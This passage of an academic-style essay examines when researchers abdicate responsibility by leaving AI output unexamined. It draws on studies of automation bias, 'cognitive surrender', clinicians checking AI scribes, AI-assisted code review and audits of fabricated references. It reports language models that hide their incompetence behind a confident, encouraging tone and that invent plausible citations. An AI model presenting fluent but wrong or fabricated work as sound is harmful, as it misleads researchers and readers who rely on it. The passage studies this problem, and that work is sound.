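A calculator can't bear responsibility, but this hardly matters when it does one narrow job almost without error. A research assistant does all kinds of tasks and makes mistakes at a rate nobody has measured, but a professor can still reasonably rely on him because he can explain how he got a result and will have to answer to her if it's wrong. A language model that writes a literature review can cover as many topics as the assistant, but it lacks his accountability and the calculator's record of accuracy. Duede similarly argues that AI shares characteristics with both scientific instruments and experts, but that our reasons for believing it is reliable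 can't be reduced to our reasons for relying on either.

A language model's failures can be harder to notice than those of a statistics package, which prints a warning when it fails to converge. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) describes how a model may perform impressively on one task and fail on a neighbouring one in equally fluent prose, so users may not know when it has stopped being competent.

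The entry on grounds is easier to dispute, because a model will explain its choices at length when asked. But, as *Cybernetic and Epistemic* points out, a reader can't tell from a one-sentence explanation alone whether it is true or just heads off further questions. Suppose a model explains that it left out a trial because the sample was too small. If the researcher finds that it kept three smaller trials, she knows the explanation was wrong or incomplete. People also misreport their own reasons, so the human assistant's advantage is a matter of degree, and a complete log of a model's searches could remove some of it.

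Tools differ in how much work they take over from a researcher. Suppose she wants the average effect of a drug across forty trials. With a calculator, she doesn't have to check the arithmetic, but she has to choose the right formula and enter the right numbers. A statistical package also computes the weights and the margin of error, but she still has to decide whether the trials are similar enough to combine. A database search saves her from going through thousands of titles, but she has to choose the database and search terms, and read what it finds.

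The assistant can relieve her of more, because he can extract the numbers, check them against the papers, and answer for that part of the work if he stays on the project. She remains responsible for choosing someone competent and supervising him. A language model could do every one of these jobs, perhaps well, but unless there is evidence of how well it does them, it relieves her only of labour. None of the five can decide for her which confidential data she may share, or tell readers on her behalf how she did the work.

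### When an AI system is an ordinary tool

Testing can justify relying on an AI system for a particular task as one would rely on a calculator. Suppose a researcher wants to find the randomised trials among 20,000 abstracts. She and a colleague sort a random sample by hand until they have found 300 trials. They then run a fixed version of a model, with fixed instructions, on the same sample, and it finds all 300. If the model missed 1% of trials in general, the chance of it finding all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So its true miss rate is probably no higher than about 1%.

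She can now let the model sort the remaining abstracts without reading the ones it rejects. She has met her duty to check by testing the model, and if she reports the test, readers can judge whether it was good enough. She still has to answer for using the model. Like using a tested thermometer, this isn't epistemic abdication.

However, her test supports only the use she tested. It wouldn't support using the model on abstracts in Korean, or switching to a new version released halfway through. It also wouldn't support asking the model which trials are well designed, since that is a different task with its own error rate.

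Testing is harder when nobody knows the right answers. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) proposes behavioural tests for such cases. They sort a model's recommendations by whether the support for them fails to cover the user's situation, covers only some more specific versions of it, covers all of it, or extends beyond it. This could expose a recommendation that depends on a detail the user forgot to mention. But like robustness analysis, the tests can miss a mistake that the model makes in every version of the question. The paper itself distinguishes this kind of warrant from correctness.

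For Karnatak and colleagues, a system with a good record deserves reliance only if it also signals the limits of its competence, lets users inspect and contest a particular output, and treats them as people with relevant knowledge of their own. They think these conditions apply less to outputs used only as low-stakes data points. Sorting abstracts can be close to that, depending on how serious it would be to miss a trial. The conditions seem much more important for a written synthesis, because readers may take its claims into their own reasoning and couldn't tell from a low average error rate which sentences are wrong.

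### Can anyone answer for a whole paper?

Levy raises a different problem for the comparison with colleagues. If human authors can't answer for their papers either, it seems unfair to demand that a researcher who used a model answer for theirs.

Levy interprets the responsibility that COPE expects of authors as answerability, which means being in a position to assert the paper's conclusions and stand behind them as the product of reliable methods. He agrees that AI systems can't do this, but points out that many human authors can't either. A data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor who runs one site of a large trial may be unable to comment usefully on the rest. Some scientific models have developed in ways that nobody can now retrace. In the most collaborative research, there may be nobody, including the lead author, who both understands the paper's overall contribution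 and can vouch for each part. Journals still credit these people as authors, so in practice authorship can't require answering for the whole paper.

On another, weaker reading of ICMJE's rule, authors only have to make sure that somebody investigates any questions about the work. Levy thinks this requires too little, because a research coordinator who took no part in the research could do it. That objection isn't very strong, because ICMJE separately requires authors to make a substantial contribution, which the coordinator didn't do.

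Levy sets out three options:

1. Journals could drop accountability and grant authorship for any substantial intellectual contribution. They might then have to accept AI systems as authors.
2. They could enforce ICMJE's criteria strictly. This would exclude AI systems along with a great many people, who might receive a lesser status that Levy calls "authorship-lite", and many important papers would have no full author.
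3. They could require each author to make a significant contribution and to answer for that contribution alone.

Levy regards local responsibility, the third option, as the smallest change to current practice. It would still exclude AI systems, because they can't take responsibility even for part of a study. It also matches how Hardwig's physicists worked. The Ethics Blog, which points readers to a published reply to Levy by Gert Helgesson and William Bülow, sensibly adds that an author who suspects irregularities elsewhere in the study must point them out and, unless they can be dismissed immediately, act to have them investigated.

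Local responsibility works less well when a contributor's part came from a model. Suppose five people write up a clinical trial. The statistician has a model do the entire analysis and passes on the results without examining them. The doctor who writes the discussion relies on her because she is well trained and has always been careful. In Hardwig's terms, he has good reasons to believe that she has good reasons for her results. But this time she doesn't have them, and when a reader asks why fourteen patients are missing from the analysis, she can't explain it.

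The doctor hasn't abdicated, because he relied on a person who could take over the responsibility and seemed to have done so. The statistician has abdicated, even if responsibility is local. She could have answered the reader if she had examined the analysis, or at least recorded which patients the model excluded and why. Testing the same procedure on simulated data with a known result would have given her another reason to rely on it.

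Levy also suggests that accountability may belong to the scientific community as a whole. Hardwig similarly considers whether a community might know what no single member knows. But in his example, each piece of evidence is held by some member. If no member of the team has examined the trial analysis, combining what the members know doesn't make up for that.

One could reply that the journal should judge only the manuscript. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) calls the worry about "authorless" papers a pseudo-problem, because a journal's job is to certify that a manuscript makes a competent and original contribution, and editors are poorly placed to police how it was produced. This reply is more convincing for a philosophical essay, whose argument is all on the page, than for a trial report, whose reviewers may have no way of knowing about the fourteen patients.

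### Offloading and deference

Cognitive offloading means using something outside one's head to reduce mental effort, as when a person writes a shopping list. The term describes only how someone does a task, so a person can offload work and still meet every responsibility that goes with it. The researcher who tested her abstract-sorting model, for example, offloaded thousands of judgements without abdicating.

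The amount of AI text in a document is a poor guide to abdication. *Negotiating epistemic authority in AI-assisted lesson planning* (Pang, Zuo and Li, 2026) examines 34 decisions by five trainee mathematics teachers in China who planned lessons with generative AI. It classifies each decision by whose reasons determined what went into the plan. The trainees retained authority in 16 decisions, shared it with the AI in 12 and ceded it in 6. A trainee who kept the AI's exact wording still counted as retaining authority if she had judged it by a criterion of her own, such as whether the mathematics was sound. The AI's own confirmation didn't count as a reason. In four episodes, trainees doubted an output and asked the same AI to validate it, which gave them no independent evidence. The researchers chose the five for their variety, so the proportions don't show how common each pattern is among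 teachers.

In three further episodes, a single trainee recognised a teaching problem but didn't plan a response to it. Pang and colleagues treat this separately from adopting AI output without evaluation, since forgetfulness or lack of time could explain it just as well as a belief that the AI knew better. A researcher can abdicate in the same way if she thinks a model's summary is probably wrong, means to look into it, and submits it anyway because a deadline is close.

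Deference, by contrast, can be the right response to a better judge. Hardwig argues that a layperson who insists on thinking for himself about a specialist question will usually end up with worse beliefs. Lange wants people to keep weighing their own reasons alongside an AI system's output and to keep assessing whether the system is still reliable. The two differ over how far to defer, but on either view it can be sensible to believe something without checking it.

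The difficult case is when the AI system is the better judge. Suppose a historian reads Hungarian badly, and good tests show that a model translates sixteenth-century Hungarian letters more accurately than any translator she could hire. If she corrected its translations herself, she would make her book worse. She should defer to it, and she can do this without abdicating if she has looked at the tests, knows that they cover letters of this kind, tells her readers who or what made the translations, and can have an expert check any disputed passage.

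A second historian might choose the same model because it was free and print the same translations without asking how well it reads old Hungarian. Her translations would be just as accurate, but she would have had no reason to expect that. If a reader questioned one, she could only tell him which model she had used.

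## Why do competent people leave AI output unexamined, and when are they excused?

Many people who leave AI output unexamined have already seen it go wrong. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees trusted a language model's output without checking it, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too heavily. The figures don't measure how much of that output needed checking, since an employee who doesn't check the wording of a birthday card counts the same as one who doesn't check a safety report. But people who have made such mistakes have reason to know that the output can be wrong, so ignorance of the problem can't be the whole explanation.

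Competent people leave AI output unexamined sometimes for psychological reasons and sometimes because of their working conditions, and how much they are to blame depends partly on which it was. A researcher who had all week and felt no need to open the sources is harder to excuse than one whose employer gave her an hour.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, aviation researchers described it first, and others later found it among doctors who use decision-support software. The review highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI product had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system,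 but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Experience helped, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Some of the gap may come from right suggestions improving ratings, as well as from wrong ones misleading radiologists. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to clinics, because the AI system was simulated.

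*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to automated output, seems to increase when the output is harder to check independently. Showing users the reasons for a recommendation doesn't consistently help, and can make them trust a wrong one more. If this also holds for research, people who delegate a literature review are especially likely to defer, because checking forty papers is much harder than looking at one image.

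Doctors at work may behave better than radiologists in an experiment. In a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps to prepare patients' visits to specialists, a classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* treats this as compelling evidence that the doctors had not simply adopted the chatbot's text. That may be too strong, because the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway. In that case, we learn little from the trial about what they would do with a wrong suggestion.

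### The feeling of understanding

Unlike the radiologists, a researcher who reads a model's literature review usually doesn't have the evidence in front of her, and the review may leave her feeling that she knows the field. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists who use AI may fall into such "illusions of understanding", believing that they understand more than they do.

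Messeri and Crockett describe several illusions of understanding that AI can give researchers. A researcher who can repeat a model's account of why sleep helps memory may think she could explain it herself. She may think she has considered every plausible hypothesis when she has considered only the ones her AI tools can test. She may also think a tool has no point of view when its training data and designers gave it one. The argument is based on earlier research into human thinking, not on an experiment with scientists using AI, but it would explain why a careful person might skip a check. A researcher usually goes back to her sources because she senses that she hasn't quite understood something, and a fluent summary can remove that sense even if she still doesn't understand.

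*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* calls a similar condition "epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation. It points to a shift from search engines, which return a list of documents and leave the user to decide which to believe, to language models, which return a single answer that may omit any disagreement among the sources. Users who don't see that disagreement lose a reason to read further.

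In *AI Sprints*, Berry (2025), who studies digital culture at the University of Sussex, describes using Google's Gemini to write educational software. He asked it to extract text from complicated, loosely structured documents, and assumed it could because it had handled simpler tasks. The approach was unworkable, but nothing in Gemini's replies indicated this. It produced increasingly complicated and broken code in the same encouraging tone, and he persisted with it. He made progress on his second attempt, after he realised that the extraction code was at fault and worked out a better approach himself.

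Berry was misled by what he calls the "competence effect", in which a chatbot's confident manner hides its inability to do the task. He compares it with the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot whose users credited a few simple text rules with understanding. ELIZA's users had to overlook its obvious repetition, whereas someone who uses a language model for research gets plausible analysis and correct-looking citations, which seem to confirm that the model is competent. This is one man's account of a program of about a thousand lines, so it doesn't show how common the effect is.

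Berry found out because broken code fails when somebody runs it, but he thinks the danger is greater in interpretation. For example, a sociologist might ask a model to sort interviews about insecure work into themes, and get "job insecurity", "wellbeing" and "work-life balance". The themes sound reasonable, but they may come from the management and self-help literature in the training data, and they leave out the questions about power that a critical sociologist would ask. She could check every quotation against the transcripts and still not notice this.

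### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how far people will follow an AI system that is wrong. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces their own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about the rest.

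Shaw and Nave gave participants seven problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, held in a university laboratory, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as much or as little as they liked. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

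| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the problems. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident in their answers than people who worked alone (77 versus 65 out of 100), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time.

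The 79.8% probably overstates how often people surrendered, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the tempting ones and people who worked alone got more than half of the problems wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random. That fall is an average over all the problems, including those on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on people who did consult it was probably larger.

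The second experiment, with 485 people, tested time pressure. Roughly half of them had 30 seconds for each problem. On problems without the chatbot, their accuracy was 32.6%, against 46.9% for people with unlimited time. But the time limit made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot when it was wrong (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without it).

In the third experiment, 238 of 450 online participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who got neither payment nor feedback. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

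In these experiments, people with all the time they wanted still followed wrong answers, so lack of time can't be the only cause. People followed them less when they had something to gain from being right, so the habit is partly under their control. Intelligence didn't reliably protect people. Those with higher scores on a short reasoning test followed the chatbot's wrong answers less often in the first experiment, but in the second the scores didn't predict how often people followed its advice. Trust in AI predicted this in both experiments.

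The participants came from a university's laboratory pool and from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They weren't working as researchers, and the problems were puzzles psychologists had designed to mislead. The participants owed nobody a correct answer, so none of them committed epistemic abdication. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be sensible when the AI system is the better judge.

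Studies of working researchers are smaller and describe more caution. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), 15 researchers thought aloud as they used AI in the early stages of research. Ten of them kept it to low-stakes tasks and did the core scientific work themselves. One compared the error bars in an AI-generated plot with those from their other projects. *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) studied people who assess whether animal results carry over to humans. They had encountered fabricated publications and inaccurate summaries, and now put less effort into finding papers and more into checking them. Some found summaries hard to check because the tool didn't link its claims to the supporting passages.

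People may describe better habits to an interviewer than they keep on a busy day. Still, these researchers knew what to look for and did look, which suggests that expertise in one's own subject helps. But such checking takes time, which employers don't always provide.

### More output than anyone can check

Atiku and Olakotan (2026), in *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, studied AI scribes, which draft notes of medical consultations for clinicians to check and sign. They searched seven Reddit forums for discussions of what happened after the tools had become routine, and found 39 relevant incidents in five threads from 2024 and 2025. They infer from these that clinicians have a "verification budget", a limit on the mental effort they will put into checking a machine.

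Employers can take up the time clinicians need for checking. One clinician described a job offer that combined AI tools with a demand to eventually see at least 21 patients a day, five days a week. If checking each note takes three minutes, 21 notes take over an hour, and the hour that the AI scribe saved may already have gone to extra patients. Atiku and Olakotan add that some errors take longer to find than others. A clinician can see a false statement in the note, but she has to remember the conversation to notice that a symptom is missing.

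Atiku and Olakotan describe clinicians who lose faith in the AI tool, check it more and more intensively, and eventually reject it. One called the output "untrustworthy garbage". One might instead expect tired clinicians to start signing notes unread. The study can't determine whether they also let unsafe notes through, and it doesn't measure a threshold at which checking fails. Its evidence is also thin, because it comes from Reddit, where people post when something annoys them, and nobody could confirm that the posters had the jobs they claimed.

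The study's most useful idea is its distinction between formal and supported accountability. An employer creates formal accountability by requiring a signature. Accountability is supported only if the signer also has the time, attention and access to evidence needed to judge what she is signing.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when output grows faster than the capacity to check it. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before the company merges it into the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

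The average active developer's output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 but the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI software rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%.

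As far as the data show, the reviewers hadn't become lazier. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, so these figures don't show how much code went unexamined. Reviewers didn't give AI-authored code less attention either. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month, the AI-authored ones were just as likely to get a human review, and took about 20% longer to be merged after that review.

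The obvious signs of quality barely changed. He and colleagues call the merge rate, the share of pull requests the company accepted, essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A manager could reasonably take this as evidence that the company had been reviewing too much.

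He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality once software does much of the reviewing, and neither merges nor reverts capture hidden defects, outages or code that nobody can maintain. They also studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and its developers were not randomly assigned times to adopt the tools, so the exact effect on output is uncertain. The result is even less reassuring for research, because faulty software often fails in front of a user, who complains, while a literature review can misdescribe a trial without any visible failure.

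Other companies show the pattern less clearly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-assisted ones less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people may account for much of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, most pull requests that a human made with AI were closed without explicit review. It also found that those from people with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, although one would expect projects to look hardest at newcomers' work.

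### Who is at fault?

When nobody has examined a result, it can be hard to say who deserves the blame. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) explains that we usually hold a person accountable only if she knew what she was doing and had control over it. AI systems can make both conditions fail. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way that neither its operator nor its developers could have predicted, it may not be fair to blame anyone, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

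In research, the gap is usually smaller than it looks. The researcher in version C could not have predicted which references the model would fabricate, but she knew that she hadn't read the draft, and she had full control over whether to submit it. Zeiser similarly argues that, for decisions in general, a person who relied on an opaque system may be unable to explain the decision and still deserve blame for negligence.

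Zeiser is mainly concerned with a different problem, which he calls the attributability gap. A decision is attributable to a person if it reflects her values. He imagines a recruiter, Susan, who cares about diversity and specialist skills but is wary of workaholics. She lets an AI system rank the applicants but can't see how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, the decision depends on values she has never endorsed, so it is less attributable to her. This is true even if those values happen to match her own, because she can't endorse them without knowing what they are.

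The same thing can happen to a researcher who checks every sentence. Suppose she asks a model for the twenty strongest studies of a reading programme in schools, reads them all and describes them accurately. The model has favoured large trials with test scores over smaller studies of whether the children still read a year later. Her conclusion that the programme works therefore rests on a view of success that she never considered. To meet her responsibilities, she also has to decide what she is looking for and select the studies by that standard.

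Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the human nearest to it takes the blame, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. Atiku and Olakotan apply the term to clinicians who have to sign for AI-generated notes. A clinician who sees 21 patients a day, must use an AI scribe and has no time to check its notes is plausibly in a moral crumple zone, and her signature lets the hospital say that a professional approved them.

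Some people who are blamed for an AI's mistake did have control over how it was used. An academic who chose the model, the task and the deadline had nearly all the control that mattered. She can't compare herself to a clinician who had little control just because she was also the last human to touch the document.

People who leave AI output unexamined commonly say that they had no time, that they weren't able to check it, or that somebody ordered them to use it. Each excuse sometimes reduces the blame, but the responsibility remains. Someone who couldn't have checked the output may still be to blame for an earlier choice that put her in that position, so we have to consider that choice as well as what she could do afterwards.

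### "I had no time"

A person short of time often can't check everything, but she can usually claim less. If a researcher has three hours until a deadline and a model's review of forty papers, each of which takes fifteen minutes to check, she can check twelve. She can submit a shorter review based on those twelve or, if the recipient will accept a draft, send all forty and mark which ones she has checked. Although the deadline explains why she left twenty-eight papers unchecked, it doesn't explain presenting them as checked.

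People are excused for leaving AI output unexamined when claiming less would be impossible or would do more harm. During an outbreak of an unfamiliar disease, a doctor might have ten minutes to decide on a treatment and nobody to ask. She relies on a model's summary of the evidence because the alternative is to guess. If the summary turns out to be wrong, blaming her would be unfair. She still has to tell the patient's next doctor where the information came from, which takes a few seconds.

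The institution is mostly at fault when it gives people more work than they can properly check. Reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied didn't choose to receive twice as many pull requests. Management set a target that counted merged changes but not the quality of the reviews, and late in the study period the company began to approve some changes automatically. If a serious defect got through, most of the blame should fall on whoever decided to raise output without providing enough reviewers. A reviewer would still share the blame if she had approved a change she could see was dangerous, or had never told anyone she couldn't keep up.

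A lack of time doesn't excuse someone who caused it. Suppose a doctoral student has known her deadline for months but leaves her literature review until the last weekend, then has a model write it because she has no time to read. She should have asked for an extension or submitted a less complete chapter instead of delegating the review at all.

Shaw and Nave's second experiment is another reason to be careful with this excuse. People with unlimited time followed the chatbot when it was wrong about as often as people with 30 seconds. Someone who says she would have checked if she had had an extra day may be sincere, but her excuse is more convincing if she usually checks such things when she has time.

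### "I wasn't able to check it"

A person who knows they can't judge the output normally has a reason not to delegate the task without help. The biologist who reported a regression despite a warning he didn't understand has an explanation for missing the error but no excuse for publishing the numbers.

He would have a better excuse if he had no reason to suspect that anything was beyond him. The competence effect makes such cases more common. A junior researcher may sincerely think she can judge a model's themes if she has only seen tidy ones and nobody has taught her what a critical sociologist would find missing. On FitzPatrick's account, her ignorance isn't culpable if nobody could reasonably have expected her to find out. Her supervisor, who read the themes and knows the field, would have difficulty claiming the same excuse.

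Institutions create this problem when they use AI to shift work to people who aren't trained for it. A hospital might stop paying its statistician and ask a librarian to run meta-analyses with a model, on the grounds that the software now does the mathematics. The librarian can check whether the trials exist and whether the model copied their results correctly, but not whether the trials should have been combined. If she says so and the hospital publishes anyway, the managers are responsible, because they removed the only person able to check. She shares the responsibility if she keeps quiet and signs the analysis as its author.

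A competent person may also examine the output and still miss the error. In the Dratsch experiment, the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. A radiologist who looks carefully at the image and is misled by the suggestion has made a mistake, but she hasn't abdicated, because she did the examination her job requires. She would have abdicated if she had copied the suggestion without looking. The rating would be the same in both cases, so a hospital would have to find out how she worked to judge her fairly.

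### "I was told to"

The strength of this excuse depends on what the employer ordered. Many employers now expect their staff to use AI. According to He and colleagues, Shopify expects all its staff to use AI well, and Coinbase fired engineers who hadn't taken it up. But an order to use AI isn't an order to leave its output unexamined, so it doesn't excuse an employee who has enough time and skill to check that output.

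The head of a laboratory may order a postdoctoral researcher to put a model's literature review into a grant application without checking it, because the portal closes at five. They both still have a responsibility to the funder. She can tell him in writing which parts nobody has checked and suggest cutting them. If he submits the review anyway under his own name, he is mainly to blame, because he knew about the problem and had the final decision.

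It is worse if the laboratory head orders the researcher to say she has checked the references when she hasn't. He is then telling her to deceive the funder, and someone who could refuse without risking much has no excuse for obeying. But a researcher whose visa depends on the job would risk far more by refusing, and most people would blame her less for giving in. She would still have to help correct the application once it was safe, and the laboratory head would deserve more blame for exploiting her dependence on the job.

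If we blame the institution rather than the individual, we should be able to name someone in it who is responsible. Otherwise the postdoctoral researcher blames the laboratory head, the laboratory head blames the university's demand for more grants, and the university blames the competition. That leaves a responsibility gap that AI did not cause. In this case, the university may have pressured the laboratory head, but he could have sent a shorter application.

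## What does the published research record show?

Most unexamined AI output looks like any other text once a journal has published it. Fabricated references are an exception, because anyone can search for a cited paper and find that it doesn't exist. Two teams have each checked about a hundred million references this way. Both found that fabricated references rose steeply from mid-2024, but their estimates of the rate in biomedical papers differ roughly twentyfold.

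### Fabricated references in biomedical papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published their audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they scanned about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, all from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. Their software looked up the PubMed number attached to each reference and compared that record with what the paper claimed to cite. If the two didn't match, it searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team called a reference fabricated if it appeared in none of the four, and counted it as an ordinary error if the work existed under a different number.

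They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the rate had risen to one in 458, and over the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose even faster, from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

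About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. At the other extreme, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery were fabricated. Each of the 18 suited the paper's narrow topic and listed real urologists as authors.

Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, against 10.6 for other papers. This is worrying because writers of clinical guidelines rely heavily on reviews. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, other articles have already cited some of the non-existent works from the urology paper, and some of those works appear in systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

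Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, all but about 45. They may not have known about most of these, since nobody had looked for fabricated references on such a scale before. Topaz and colleagues want publishers to check references automatically before peer review, screen the papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on fabricated works.

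Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the auditors delegated some of their own work to AI, using it to tell fabricated references from harmless differences, such as an abbreviated title. But they measured its precision at 91%, meaning that about nine in ten of the references it flagged as fabricated really were. Practical Neurology points out that they didn't estimate how many fabricated references it missed.

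### Fabricated references in four repositories

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered more fields, with 111 million references from about 2.5 million other papers. The papers came from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and the Social Science Research Network, or SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The study used a random 10% of recent PubMed Central papers.

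They didn't try to decide whether any particular reference was fabricated. Even before ChatGPT, some references matched nothing in the databases because of formatting faults or because the databases didn't list the work. Zhao and colleagues measured this ordinary failure rate and attributed the later increase to language models. In simplified form, if u₀ is the share of references that matched nothing before late 2022, and uₜ is the share in month t, then the estimated share of hallucinated references is:

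hₜ = uₜ − u₀

If 1.0% of references matched nothing in 2022 and 1.4% match nothing now, then h, the share of references that are hallucinated, is 0.4%. A million new references would include about 4,000 hallucinated ones, but nobody could tell which of the 14,000 unmatched references they were.

The matching itself took several steps. The software searched two large databases for each title and found 95.1% of them. A language model then helped to remove items that weren't academic works and to repair titles that the software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked for those on Google Scholar. Their estimates for August 2025 were:

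| Repository | Share of references hallucinated | Hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The widely quoted figure of 146,932 hallucinated references in the four repositories in 2025 is partly a projection, because it assumes that the trends continued until December. It also depends heavily on PubMed Central, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the August total. Zhao and colleagues appear to have scaled up the PubMed Central count from their 10% sample.

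Rates of hallucinated references were highest in the social sciences and computer science, where researchers reportedly use language models for writing more than those in most other fields. Within arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated references, with a moderate correlation of 0.44. This fits the timing, but it can't show how any one reference got into a paper.

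Zhao and colleagues also found that most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of unmatched references, rather than from a few authors producing papers full of invented works. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by 0.1 points. An author who gets a mostly accurate list from a model and opens the first few sources may see no reason to open the rest.

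Last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published less before 2023 than last authors on similar papers, by 62.1% on arXiv and 73.2% on SSRN. Hallucinated references were also more common in papers by one author or a small team. Inexperienced authors are less likely to notice an unfamiliar title in their field, and someone who writes alone has no colleague to catch it.

The real researchers named in hallucinated references tended to be prominent. They had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names. Credit therefore goes to them, for papers they never wrote, instead of to the people whose work the author should have cited.

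### Why the estimates differ

The two audits count different things, so their totals aren't two estimates of the same number.

| | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.47 million biomedical papers | 2.5 million papers from four repositories |
| References | 97.1 million with a PubMed number | 111 million |
| Period | January 2023 to February 2026 | From January 2020, with estimates up to August 2025 |
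| What they counted | Individual references that they found in none of four databases | The increase in unmatched references since late 2022 |
| Result | 4,046 found | 146,932 estimated for 2025 |

We can compare the two studies' rates more directly within PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.27% means about one reference in 370 was hallucinated in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate for the end of 2025 is about one reference in 7,700.

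The most likely reason is how Topaz and colleagues chose which references to check. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that they began with 125.6 million references and excluded the 23% without a PubMed number. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed number of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter their count only if it carried another article's number, and many probably carried none. Their total is therefore best read as a minimum, and the change over time is more informative than the level.

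Zhao and colleagues' estimate of fabricated references could be too high if real works that databases don't list have become more common in reference lists since 2022. It could also be too low, because the researchers counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title. A fabricated reference that enough authors had copied would have been counted as real.

### What a fabricated reference proves

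A fabricated reference is strong evidence that the author cited a paper without opening it, since the paper doesn't exist, but it is much weaker evidence that she delegated anything to AI.

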